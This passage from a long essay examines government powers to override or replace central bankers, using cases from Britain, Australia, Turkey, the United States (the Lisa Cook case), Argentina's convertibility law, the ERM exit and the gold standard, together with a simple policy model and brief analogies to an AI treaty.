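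Parliament responded in 2012 by giving the Treasury a power to direct the Bank in a financial crisis. The Treasury can use it if the Bank has formally warned that public money is at risk and the Treasury believes a direction is necessary to deal with a serious threat to financial stability. It can also use the power if it has already had to commit public money. The power covers emergency lending and the handling of failing banks, but not interest rates. The Treasury must show the direction to Parliament as soon as practicable, unless secrecy is necessary to keep the financial system stable. Even then, it has agreed to tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence.

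If an override is easier to use in an emergency, someone has to certify that there is one. In the first situation, the certificate comes partly from the Bank, the body the government would overrule. The Bank has no wish to invent an emergency but might be slow to admit one. In 1984 the chancellor heard about the rescue of Johnson Matthey, a failing bank, only on the morning of the crisis. The 2012 act therefore requires the Bank to notify the Treasury immediately.

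### Two explanations for an empty record

Lohmann's model predicts that the override will go unused, but it would also go unused if the bank simply followed the government's instructions.

Britain shows that how often an override is used is a poor guide to a central bank's independence. From 1946 until 1997, chancellors decided interest rates on the Bank of England's advice, and the general power of direction meant that they would win any disagreement. Since then the Bank has set rates itself. The government has issued no directions in either period.

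Australia's record divides in a similar way. According to Morris, the Treasury kept running monetary policy after the 1959 act, and this had changed only by the 1980s. So for roughly the first two decades, the government had no central bank decisions to override. Even in 1989 the treasurer, Paul Keating, said that the central bankers "do what I say". Bernie Fraser, who became governor that year, later replied that Keating had also complained about the bank acting against his wishes.

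There is some direct evidence that threats worked. In 1982 the treasurer, John Howard, wanted the bank to release part of the deposits that commercial banks had to keep with it, on condition that they lent the money for home purchases. The departing governor warned him that a formal request would start a "civil war", but Howard made one anyway. When the new governor suggested other ways to help home buyers, Howard asked whether the bank was refusing, which raised the possibility of an override. The bank then agreed.

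Keating has said that he once threatened an override too, to make the bank raise interest rates. That fits the running example, where the government wants lower inflation than the banker in a boom. But the evidence is Keating's own account, and he had an interest in appearing tough on inflation.

By 2007 the bank was plainly acting independently. That November it raised interest rates by a quarter point, less than three weeks before an election that Howard, by then prime minister, went on to lose. His government did not overrule it. In the model's terms, the override cost exceeded what the government would have gained from preventing the rise, as it is supposed to in an ordinary year.

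### Does a written override protect the bank?

Politicians without a formal override have found other ways to control a central bank. During the First World War, the US Treasury wanted to sell bonds at below-market interest rates, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend cheaply to banks that bought them. In 1919, with inflation rising, Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Fed, told the Treasury secretary that he would raise the bank's lending rate. The secretary threatened to ask the president to remove him.

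In 1935 Congress took the Treasury secretary off the Federal Reserve's board, but this changed little in practice. The Federal Reserve again held down the government's borrowing costs during the Second World War. When it wanted to end a preferential lending rate in 1945, it waited until the following April for the Treasury to consent. The broader commitment to support government bonds lasted until the two institutions reached an agreement in 1951.

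Salib and Skinner conclude that a narrow, public override might protect a central bank better than no override, because Parliament, the courts and the bank can then point to it as the proper way to intervene. They also noticed that a broad power attracts demands to use it. British MPs wanted the Treasury to use its broad 1946 power to make the Bank of England publish its governors' salaries, and in 1953 one MP wanted it used to get new banknotes with the Queen's portrait issued in time for her coronation. The Treasury has had far fewer requests to use its narrower powers.

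The comparison between Britain and the United States is suggestive, but the periods are very different. The worst American examples come from two world wars and their aftermath, while Britain's narrow power over monetary policy dates only from 1998. Britain also had a written override from 1946 to 1997, when the Bank of England had no independence in monetary policy, so if writing the power down helps, the benefit must come from the conditions attached to it. A narrow power does not stop politicians from using informal pressure, though it may make that pressure harder to defend.

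### Australia's attempt to give up its override

In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended abolishing the treasurer's override power. The review acknowledged that no treasurer had ever used it, but warned that a future government might use it, or threaten to, in a way that undermined the bank.

The Labor government included the repeal in a bill. At first the conservative opposition supported the repeal, and only the Greens were against it. As living costs stayed high and the 2025 election approached, the opposition changed its mind, and in March 2024 its senators wrote that the bank's independence must not be absolute. Parliament created a separate board to set interest rates but kept the override. The new law requires the board's members to act independently and without direction, but makes this subject to the rest of the act, including section 11.

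The parties had almost reversed their positions on the power. CPSA's *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*, a defence of the power by an Australian pensioners' association, traces it to a Labor government in 1945 and notes that a conservative government kept it in 1959. In that year's debate, Labor members warned against weakening political control of money.

Morris thinks Parliament was right to keep the power. When a central bank raises interest rates to bring down inflation, some people lose their jobs and others are paid less than they would have been, while lenders gain. In her view, people who make choices like this should answer to voters. In Australia the bank answers to the treasurer, the treasurer to Parliament and Parliament to the public, and removing the override would break that chain. She also values the threat of an override because it makes the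 government and the bank talk before they quarrel. She cites Howard and Keating as examples.

The Howard case can equally support the review. A treasurer made the central bank direct money into home loans in the year before an election, which is the kind of favour that independence is meant to prevent. Morris counts the episode as a success for dialogue because the bank became more flexible, but her account does not establish whether the public benefited.

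Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes the best-known democratic case for central bank independence. He argues that a government that controls the money supply can use surprise inflation to take wealth from its citizens without passing a tax, so an independent bank protects the legislature's control over taxation. The legislature still sets the bank's goal and can change the law. Morris replies that giving such a power to unelected officials is no more democratic. Defenders of independence can answer that these officials have less to gain from misusing it, since they do not need to pay for promises to voters.

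Tucker and Morris disagree less about overrides than this suggests. Salib and Skinner report that Tucker accepts an override if it is public, rare, tied to clear criteria and open to legislative scrutiny. He also thinks legislatures should not delegate decisions that involve large transfers between groups. Morris agrees, and argues that delegating monetary policy violates this principle.

The economist Charles Goodhart has explained why many of his colleagues thought otherwise. If unemployment returns to the same level regardless of inflation, a central bank that aims only for stable prices makes no lasting choice between prices and jobs. This holds in the running example, where average output is the same under every arrangement. But in a slump, Rogoff's best banker lets output fall by 4 percent, while the ideal rule would limit the fall to 3 percent. Somebody has to decide how to divide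 the damage between prices and jobs, and Morris has the stronger argument on this point.

New Zealand's override would let elected politicians decide, in public and for a limited time, that jobs matter more than the bank's usual goal. The bank would still choose the interest rate, so supporting this kind of override doesn't require supporting a minister's power to set the rate.

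## What happens when leaders replace central bankers instead of overruling them?

A government that can replace its central bank's governor may never need an override power. Canada's finance minister has to publish a written directive to overrule the central bank, but a leader who can appoint a new governor overnight gets the interest rate he wants without one.

In the running example, suppose the law contains an override clause with a cost of 0.56, close to the best value, and the government can also dismiss the banker at a cost of 0.125. She has to guard against whichever has the lower cost, so she allows 0.53 percent inflation in ordinary years, as she would without the clause, and the expected loss is 3.13 instead of 2.91. If dismissal costs nothing, the loss is 3.80, the same as under discretion. A stricter clause would not change these results, because the real override cost is the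 lower of the two. Parties to an AI treaty would have the same problem if they wrote a demanding override procedure but let one government replace the model in a routine update.

A dismissal also affects policy for longer than an override of one decision. Without shocks, a new governor who shares the government's wishes cuts the loss from 1 to 0.5 in the first year, while people still expect zero inflation. The loss then rises to 2 every year until somebody restores the old arrangement. A government facing an election may accept the later losses in exchange for the first-year gain.

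### Turkey's five governors

Turkish law left the central bank free to set interest rates. But in July 2018, when the country moved to a presidential system, a decree removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law and let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan choose governors alone. Over the next five years he replaced four governors.

| Governor | In office | Main interest rate | Lira per dollar at the end | Annual inflation at the end |
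|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to 6 July 2019 | 24% when he left | 5.6 | 16% |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to 7 November 2020 | Cut to 8.25%, then raised to 10.25% | 8.5 | 12% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to 20 March 2021 | Raised to 19% | 7.2 | 16% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to 9 June 2023 | Cut to 8.5% | 23.4 | 40% |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | From June 2023 | Raised to 42.5% by December 2023 | 29.5 (end of 2023) | 65% (end of 2023) |

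Erdoğan believed high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think. Çetinkaya had raised the rate to 24 percent during a currency crisis in 2018 and kept it there. Erdoğan dismissed him, saying he had told the governor several times to cut rates and the governor had not done it. Çetinkaya's deputy, Uysal, took over and cut the rate by more than four percentage points within three weeks.

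Inflation did not rise at first, and was lower when Uysal left than when he arrived. But the lira lost about a third of its value against the dollar, even though state banks sold foreign currency to support it. Economists put those sales at more than $100 billion.

Ağbal, a former finance minister, then raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 percent in four months, and the lira recovered some of its losses. His last increase, on 18 March 2021, was twice as large as investors had expected. Erdoğan dismissed him two days later without giving a reason. When markets opened on Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15 percent.

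Kavcıoğlu had argued against high interest rates in a newspaper column, but he waited until September 2021 to cut them. In mid-October Erdoğan dismissed three other members of the committee that sets rates, and a week later the committee cut the rate by two percentage points. By December it was 14 percent. The lira had fallen from about 8.5 to the dollar in September to more than 18 at its worst, and recovered only when the government promised to compensate savers who kept their money in lira. Annual inflation was 20 percent in September 2021, 36 percent in December and 85.5 percent in October 2022.

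After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed Erkan, a former bank executive, who raised rates quickly. The power to replace governors at will gave him the flexibility to reverse a failed policy within weeks of the election, but credibility was slower to return. Inflation was still 65 percent at the end of the year, and nobody could be sure that Erkan, who resigned in February 2024, would last longer than Ağbal.

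### How much of the inflation came from the dismissals

Turkey imports nearly all its oil and gas, so it would have had high inflation in 2022 under any governor. In October of that year, inflation was 10.6 percent in the euro area, about 18 percent in Poland and 21 percent in Hungary, all of which also depended on imported energy. If Turkey had been hit as hard as these countries, the shared shocks would account for some 10 to 20 of its 85 points of inflation. Turkey also had inflation of about 16 percent before Ağbal's dismissal. Subtracting both leaves some 50 to 60 points unexplained, well over half of the total. This estimate is rough, because the fall of the lira made imported oil more expensive and so enlarged the shared shock.

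The timing supports it. Turkish inflation was already 54 percent in February 2022, and Russia didn't invade Ukraine until the 24th of that month. World energy prices had been rising for a year by then, but American inflation was only about 8 percent. Some of the difference came from wages, since the Turkish government raised the minimum wage by half in January 2022, partly to make up for earlier inflation.

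In *Exchange Rate and Inflation under Weak Monetary Policy* (2023), Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee treat Turkey as an unusually clean experiment. Central banks normally change their behaviour because the economy has changed, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Turkey's central bank changed because the president held a particular belief and kept replacing governors until one acted on it. They found that the bank came to cut rates when inflation rose, and that a standard economic model predicts roughly what followed. Their study covers only one country, but it identifies the cause better than comparisons across many countries can.

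In some countries, leaders could legally dismiss central bankers with ease but don't. The OECD's survey found that the executive alone can appoint and dismiss the governor in Australia and Switzerland too. Leaders there would presumably face more resistance from their own parties, the press and investors, which makes the same legal power harder to use.

### What governor turnover shows

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored laws and also counted how often countries changed their central bank governors. Between 1950 and 1989, Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year, or about one every 33 years, while Argentina averaged 0.93. Turkey made four changes in the five years from 2019 to 2023, a rate of 0.8 a year.

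The link between turnover and inflation may run the other way, because governors can lose their jobs over high inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan tested this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), using data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governors were more likely to lose their posts after high inflation, in election years and during political instability. Once the researchers allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer helped explain differences in inflation between countries.

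In Turkey, dismissals of central bank governors have both followed economic trouble and preceded it. Uysal lost his job after the lira had fallen for months. Ağbal lost his while he was raising rates and the currency was recovering, and the worst inflation came afterwards. A turnover rate doesn't distinguish between these two dismissals. It also misses governors who keep their jobs by doing as they are told, as Kavcıoğlu did for more than two years.

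### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

American law makes replacement slow. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years. A president who serves four years can therefore expect to fill two seats, plus any that governors leave early. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", which the law does not define. The governors share the power to set interest rates with the heads of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whom the president does not appoint.

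President Donald Trump wanted much lower interest rates. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, a housing official he had appointed, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Pulte alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, Cook had claimed two homes as her main residence to borrow on better terms. Less than half an hour later Trump wrote that she must resign. On 25 August he announced that he had fired her, the first time a president had tried to fire a governor.

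Cook denied the allegation and sued. Prosecutors have not charged her. On 9 September, a district judge ordered that she keep her post while the case continued, and an appeals court left the order in place. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. The Associated Press points out that if Trump removed Cook, he could appoint her replacement and gain a majority on the board.

### The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell

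In January 2026, while Cook's case was before the Supreme Court, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell over the renovation of the bank's buildings, and served the bank with subpoenas. Powell's term as chair was due to end in May, but he could stay on the board as a governor. Trump had threatened to fire him if he stayed.

Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every Federal Reserve nominee until the matter was resolved. Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats, so his vote against a nominee could produce a tie. This was a serious obstacle for Trump, who needed the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh as Powell's successor.

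The Justice Department ended the investigation in late April, which the Associated Press described as clearing a major roadblock to Warsh's confirmation. The Senate confirmed him on 13 May, and he took office on 22 May, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). Powell stayed on as a governor, so his seat did not become vacant. In September an independent watchdog rejected the allegation against Powell.

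Tillis's threat is the most likely explanation for the end of the inquiry, though the sequence of events does not prove it. He had no authority over prosecutors, but he had leverage because replacing a central banker requires appointing a successor, which needs the Senate's approval. It also helped that he was not seeking re-election, so the president had little to threaten him with. A senator facing a primary might have kept quiet.

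### What the Supreme Court decided

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Cook while her case continued. The government had argued that only the president can judge what counts as cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence is enough, and that a court cannot keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all three arguments, writing that accepting any of them would in effect let the president fire a governor at will.

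Roberts's reasoning resembles Lohmann's model. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removing a governor, she would know it and vote with that in mind. The threat would therefore change interest rates even if the president never carried it out.

The Court did not say exactly what cause means. It asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It also rejected Cook's narrower definition, which was limited to failures such as neglect of duty, so misconduct before taking office might still count as cause.

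The decision was about procedure. Congress gave governors a fixed term, and under older precedents an official with a fixed term must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal. Trump's social media posts did not meet that standard. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. She had no right to a trial or to speak in person, since a written exchange could be enough.

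This procedure would make a justified removal only slightly harder. A president with good evidence of fraud could send it to the governor, wait a few weeks for an answer and dismiss her. The procedure is a bigger obstacle when the charge is a pretext, because it puts a weak case on paper for a court to examine. Australia's override clause has a similar effect because it makes the government publish its reasons next to the bank's. But the Supreme Court described its own review as deferential, and a president may be able to assemble a record that looks adequate.

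The order blocked only the August 2025 dismissal, according to a footnote. Trump could try to dismiss Cook again, and she could then go back to court. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, called the decision "cold comfort" because its grounds were narrow and it was decided by a single vote, News From The States reported.

### The same day, other agencies lost their protection

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, also decided on 29 June, the Court ruled six to three that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that it will affect dozens of similar agencies. Congress can no longer make it difficult for the president to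 dismiss the members of most of them.

Congress gave these agencies broad powers when it believed that their members would be hard to remove. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, suggested that Congress might never have done so otherwise. The ruling removed that protection but left the powers in place. Gorsuch noted that taking them back might require a veto-proof majority, because a president is unlikely to sign away authority he has just gained. A legislature that delegates power because a safeguard exists can therefore lose the safeguard and be unable to take the power back.

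The majority in Cook's case exempted the Federal Reserve because of its history. Roberts treated it as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which were also largely free of presidential control. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the other case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception, and how closely they would have to resemble the early banks to keep it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional too.

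Congress could still pass a statute that lists the acceptable causes for removal, specifies the hearing or abolishes the protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes. But if a later Court withdrew the exception, Congress could not restore the protection by statute.

### The second attempt

Trump used the opening in the footnote. A memorandum dated 7 October 2026 created a "committee of inquiry" to investigate Cook and report whether there was cause to remove her. Roberts had mentioned an earlier committee of that name, which President Taft set up before removing two customs officials. Trump's committee consists of Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, and two other officials he appointed. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports plans for a closed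 hearing of up to four hours on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections.

Cook could submit a written statement, evidence and witness statements, according to CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud*. Formally, this is more than the Court had required. Her lawyers at first welcomed the chance to clear her name but doubted the hearing would be genuine, because Trump had repeatedly said he had already decided to fire her. Within a week they were calling the committee biased.

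The White House warned on 3 November that the committee might draw conclusions against Cook if she stayed away. It later moved the hearing to 14 December. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, refused on her behalf in a letter dated 16 November, saying that she had no legal obligation to attend an unfair hearing and that attending would damage the Federal Reserve. According to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), she would consider appearing if the White House changed the committee's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. Lowell objected especially to Hassett, who he said had prejudged the case.

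By refusing to take part, she risks losing her chance to answer the charges if a court later finds that the hearing was fair. If she had taken part, the White House could have cited her participation as proof that it had followed the rules. The courts would then have to decide whether a president who has announced his conclusion can still hold a meaningful hearing, which the June ruling did not settle.

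WSOC-TV's *The Latest* reports that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. The new Senate, which will sit from January, could refuse to confirm a replacement for Cook. Removing her would still take away a vote for higher interest rates, but the president might not be able to fill her seat.

So far, Trump's attempt to fire Cook has not visibly made her more compliant. At the end of October she was one of two officials who voted against leaving rates unchanged. In a speech on 20 November she said that rates were still too low to deal with inflation, according to The Korea Times' *Fed's Cook says rate hikes needed to lower high inflation* (2026). She was still voting fifteen months after Trump announced that he had fired her, whereas Ağbal was gone within two days of a rate rise. But Cook has lawyers, a public cause and a court order, and a governor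 who wanted to avoid a fight might respond to the same threat by quietly voting differently.

### A new chair who raised rates

The president succeeded in replacing the chair but did not get lower interest rates. In September 2026, four months after Warsh took over, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. In late November, investors expected another rise in December.

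Warsh has one of twelve votes on the committee that sets rates, so he could not have cut them alone. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, thinks Trump sees his chair as constrained by a hostile board, which would explain why Trump returned to Cook. The case for raising rates was also strong. Inflation had been above the 2 percent target for more than five years, and a chair who ignored it would have damaged his standing with investors. The September decision shows that choosing the chair does not give a president control of policy when other members have secure seats. It is weaker evidence about what Warsh would do if a majority appointed by Trump supported him.

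For-cause protection matters here too, because it also covers the people the president appoints. If the president fires Warsh for disappointing him, Warsh can expect a court to examine the reason, whereas Kavcıoğlu knew that Erdoğan could dismiss him at any time.

### Pressure without a dismissal

Other appointees have given way without anyone threatening their jobs. Richard Nixon made Arthur Burns chair of the Federal Reserve in 1970 and pressed him to loosen policy before the 1972 election. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used this episode to study what such pressure does. He collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 such contacts and Bill Clinton had 6.

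Not every meeting involves pressure, so Drechsel used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to identify the contacts that did. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's eventually raises prices by more than 8 percent, with no lasting gain in output. Expected inflation rises more than it does after an ordinary rate cut. This is the inflation bias from the running example, produced without an override or a dismissal. The estimate depends heavily on one president, and the effects of the 1970s oil shocks are hard to separate from those of policy.

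Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) uses analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. On average, the reports described political pressure on about a tenth of the banks, nearly always for looser policy. Banks with strong legal independence also faced pressure, and inflation tended to be higher and more persistent where there was pressure. The reports cover only pressure that analysts hear about, so a minister's private phone call would usually be missing.

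Investors expect some of this pressure to work. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied the tweets in which Trump criticised the Federal Reserve during his first term. They compared the prices of interest-rate futures, which are bets on future rates, just before and just after each tweet, so that other news could rarely explain the change. On average, expected rates fell after a tweet, with larger falls for later months. An early version of the study put the total effect at about a tenth of a percentage point.

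Long-term bond yields also fell after the tweets. Investors would have demanded higher yields if they had expected the Federal Reserve to lose control of inflation, so they seem to have expected a still largely independent bank to set slightly lower rates. In Turkey, where the president could dismiss the central bank governor at will, investors sold the currency as soon as he did so.

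## What happens when a commitment has no affordable way out?

Turkey's president could change monetary policy overnight. Argentina, by contrast, passed a law in 1991 that was meant to make its monetary policy very hard to abandon. The European Central Bank's treaty protection is also very hard to undo, but nobody has tried, whereas Argentina's arrangement collapsed after less than eleven years.

### One peso, one dollar

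In early 1991 Argentine prices were rising by 27 percent a month, fast enough to multiply nearly eighteenfold in a year. That March, Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the exchange rate at 10,000 australes to the dollar. In January 1992 the peso replaced the austral, at one peso to the dollar.

The central bank could print money only to buy foreign currency. It had to hold foreign assets against all the money it issued, though about a tenth of these could be government debt in foreign currency. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) ranks the plan among the strongest commitments in Latin American history, partly because only Congress could approve a devaluation.

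Inflation fell to single digits in 1993 and stayed low, and the economy grew by nearly 6 percent a year between 1991 and 1998. But a country that cannot change its exchange rate has trouble responding to shocks. In the late 1990s the peso rose with the dollar, and in early 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentine goods became too expensive. Since the peso could not fall, wages and prices had to, and they fell slowly, during a recession. This is the rigid rule from the running example, under which each shock falls wholly on output.

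The government could have softened the recession by spending more if it had kept its debts low. Instead, it missed the deficit targets it had agreed with the International Monetary Fund every year from 1994, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004). The IMF repeatedly granted waivers. Argentina therefore faced almost no penalty for breaking its budget promises, even though breaking its monetary promise would be very damaging.

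### How belief in the law made it harder to leave

Lohmann's model treats the override cost as fixed. In Argentina it rose because people believed the promise to keep a peso worth a dollar. Dollar loans carried lower interest than peso loans, and while the promise held, borrowers had little reason to prefer pesos. By the end of the decade, most bank loans and most government debt were in foreign currency.

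A shopkeeper who earned 100,000 pesos a year and owed $200,000 had a debt of two years' income when a dollar cost one peso. At the end of 2002, when a dollar cost 3.4 pesos, the same debt was nearly seven years' income. A devaluation would bankrupt many such borrowers, then the banks that had lent to them, and would leave the government unable to pay its own debts. An AI treaty could develop the same problem if hospitals and power companies came to rely on the enforcer's systems, because switching the enforcer off would do more damage each year.

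After Brazil's devaluation, IMF staff began to study how Argentina might leave its currency peg. They did not raise the subject with the Argentine government or the IMF's own board. They feared that a leak would start a run on the peso, and they had concluded from their analysis that leaving would already be very costly. In 2001 the IMF raised its lending commitments to $22 billion without a plan for what to do if the strategy failed. The Argentine authorities refused to discuss alternatives, and the IMF did not insist.

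### The collapse

In December 2001 Argentina's government restricted bank withdrawals, the president resigned amid riots, and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 it gave up the fixed exchange rate. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's full report, output fell by 11 percent in 2002, bringing the total fall since 1998 to nearly 20 percent, and unemployment rose above 20 percent.

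By these figures, output had already fallen by about a tenth before the exit, so roughly half the decline came while the law was still in force. The law was only one cause. The evaluation office mainly blames budgets that were inconsistent with the fixed exchange rate, and says that government decisions after the exit made the collapse worse. One of these was to convert bank deposits into pesos at a higher rate than bank loans, which left the banks with losses.

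The running example shows why making an exit very damaging delays it without ruling it out. If people still expect a government to keep its promise of zero inflation, the government will break that promise once it would gain more than it would lose by doing so.

| Cost of breaking the promise | Fall in output at which the government breaks it | Society's loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2% | 9 |
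| 24.5 | 6% | 49 |
| 50 | 9% | 100 |

In Lohmann's model, the expected loss rose again at high override costs. Above a cost of 24.5 the government never intervened, because the example contained no slump deeper than 6 percent. Real economies have no such limit, so an override cost that looks prohibitive when a government makes its promise may not stop it in a deeper slump ten years later. The government then abandons the commitment because it has run out of alternatives, and it has no time to prepare.

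### Britain left in a day

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, promising to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks. Germany was keeping its interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, and Britain had to keep its own rates high during a recession. On 16 September 1992, as investors sold pounds, the government raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent for the next day. The selling continued, and that evening the government suspended Britain's membership, which it could do without a vote in Parliament.

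The interest rate rise to 15 percent never took effect, and by January the rate was 6 percent. The pound lost about 15 percent of its value against the mark within six months. The economy grew in 1993, unemployment began to fall early that year, and inflation stayed low. The government had adopted an inflation target in October 1992, so people soon knew what would replace the old promise.

Leaving still did damage. The Treasury later estimated that defending the pound had cost about £3.3 billion, and the Conservative government never recovered its reputation for managing the economy. But British households and firms mostly owed pounds, so a cheaper pound did not increase their debts. Britain had also been in the mechanism for less than two years, so people had had little time to arrange their finances around it.

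The comparison with Argentina is imperfect because Britain had lower inflation, a sounder budget and a less overvalued currency, so its exit would probably have been milder under any rules. But Britain's exit does show that a government can break a prominent monetary promise without bringing back high inflation.

### When people expect the exit

Doubts about a fixed exchange rate make it harder to keep. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that a currency will lose 15 percent of its value within three months. To keep holding it, they will want about 1.5 percent in extra interest over those months, or 6 percentage points a year. If they see a 50 percent chance, they will want 30 points a year. Interest rates that high deepen a recession and make the government more likely to abandon the fixed rate. In Britain, most mortgages had variable rates, so homeowners would soon have faced higher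 payments.

An escape clause can fail simply because people expect the government to use it, as happened earlier in the running example. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* adds that the failure may look like a sudden speculative attack. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, describes how high unemployment may make such a crisis possible. The running example can also reproduce this. Suppose the government loses 3 if it breaks its promise of zero inflation, and everyone sees the slump before signing wage contracts.

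| Slump | Gain from breaking the promise if people trust it | Gain if people expect it to be broken | Result when breaking it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | The government keeps its promise |
| 1% | 2 | 8 | Depends on what people expect |
| 2% | 4.5 | 18 | The government breaks its promise |

In the middle row, the government keeps its promise if people trust it to and breaks it otherwise. A fixed cost of leaving can therefore lead to an exit that the slump alone would not have caused.

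Raising the cost does not remove this problem. At a cost of 3, the outcome depends on expectations in slumps of between about 0.2 and 1.4 percent. At a cost of 20, it depends on them in slumps of between about 2.2 and 5.3 percent. The higher cost makes the promise safe in mild slumps, but a rumour could end it across a wider range of severe ones.

Economists dispute how many real currency crises are self-fulfilling. Krugman summarised the argument that a fixed exchange rate that could have lasted indefinitely may collapse simply because financial markets believe it will, but he was sceptical of it. He reasoned that if everyone can see the economy heading towards the point where the government must abandon the rate, speculators will sell as soon as an attack can succeed, so self-fulfilling beliefs explain little. Argentina fits his account better than Britain does, because by 2001 its debts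 and long recession had made an exit hard to avoid. Britain is a more plausible case of a government that might have kept its rate fixed if investors had trusted it.

### An exception for war

Before 1914, most large economies promised to exchange their money for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1992) that this promise had an exception everyone understood. In a major war, a government could stop exchanging notes for gold and pay for the fighting by printing money and borrowing. Once the emergency and a period of adjustment had passed, it had to return to gold at the old price.

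Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in February 1797, after fear of a French invasion caused a run on the banks. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821. Bordo and Kydland regard the repeated postponements after the war ended in 1815 as discretion, and each one gave the public a reason to doubt that Britain would ever return to gold. Parliament eventually restored the old gold price despite opposition from farmers and manufacturers hurt by falling prices. The United States stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1862, during the Civil War, and resumed at the old price in 1879, under an act that had passed Congress by a single vote.

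According to *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable*, countries returned without devaluing after 24 of 38 suspensions.

A war is a good trigger for an exception because everyone can see whether one is happening, so nobody has to certify the emergency. The expectation that the currency will regain its old value in gold also steadies it in the meantime. If a note has fallen to 80 percent of that value and people expect it to recover fully in five years, whoever holds it can expect to earn about 4.6 percent a year from the recovery alone. After the Civil War, American investors accepted lower interest on bonds payable in paper dollars than on bonds payable in gold, which suggests that they expected the paper to gain value.

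The exception worked best in countries with stable politics. Italy was off gold for more than half the period, and Argentina repeatedly left and rejoined. Both had trouble controlling their budgets, so the promise to return depended on a government's general trustworthiness as much as on the rule. Returning could also be painful. Britain returned at the old gold price in 1925, after years of falling prices, while France waited until 1928 and returned with the franc at a far lower value.

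The exception gave countries an orderly way off gold in war, the emergency they knew best, but not in a peacetime slump as severe as the Depression. Britain left gold for good in 1931, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar to raise prices. Bordo and Kydland call his decision a clear case of discretion.

### How much to commit

Cukierman and colleagues asked how strong a promise a government should make if it may later have to break it. In their model, a dependable policymaker suffers by breaking a promise and a weak one does not. The public cannot tell them apart, because both make the same promise. A shock then changes how much the country would gain from devaluing. The dependable policymaker devalues if this gain exceeds the harm from breaking the promise. A stronger promise lowers expected inflation but makes breaking it more harmful.

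If all shocks up to some maximum are equally likely, the best choice is either a full commitment or none. Let α be the probability, in the public's view, that the policymaker is dependable. The model's equations imply that he should commit only if his chance of having to break the promise is less than

1 − 3 / (2(1 + α))

This limit is 25 percent when the public is certain that he is dependable, about 17 percent when α is 0.8, and about 6 percent when α is 0.6. When α is one half or less, he should not commit if there is any chance that he will have to break his word. This all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption about shocks, and with other shocks a partial commitment can be best.

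So a government needs a good deal of trust before a strong commitment is worthwhile. Cukierman and colleagues accept the awkward conclusion that governments will make strong commitments when they may no longer need them.

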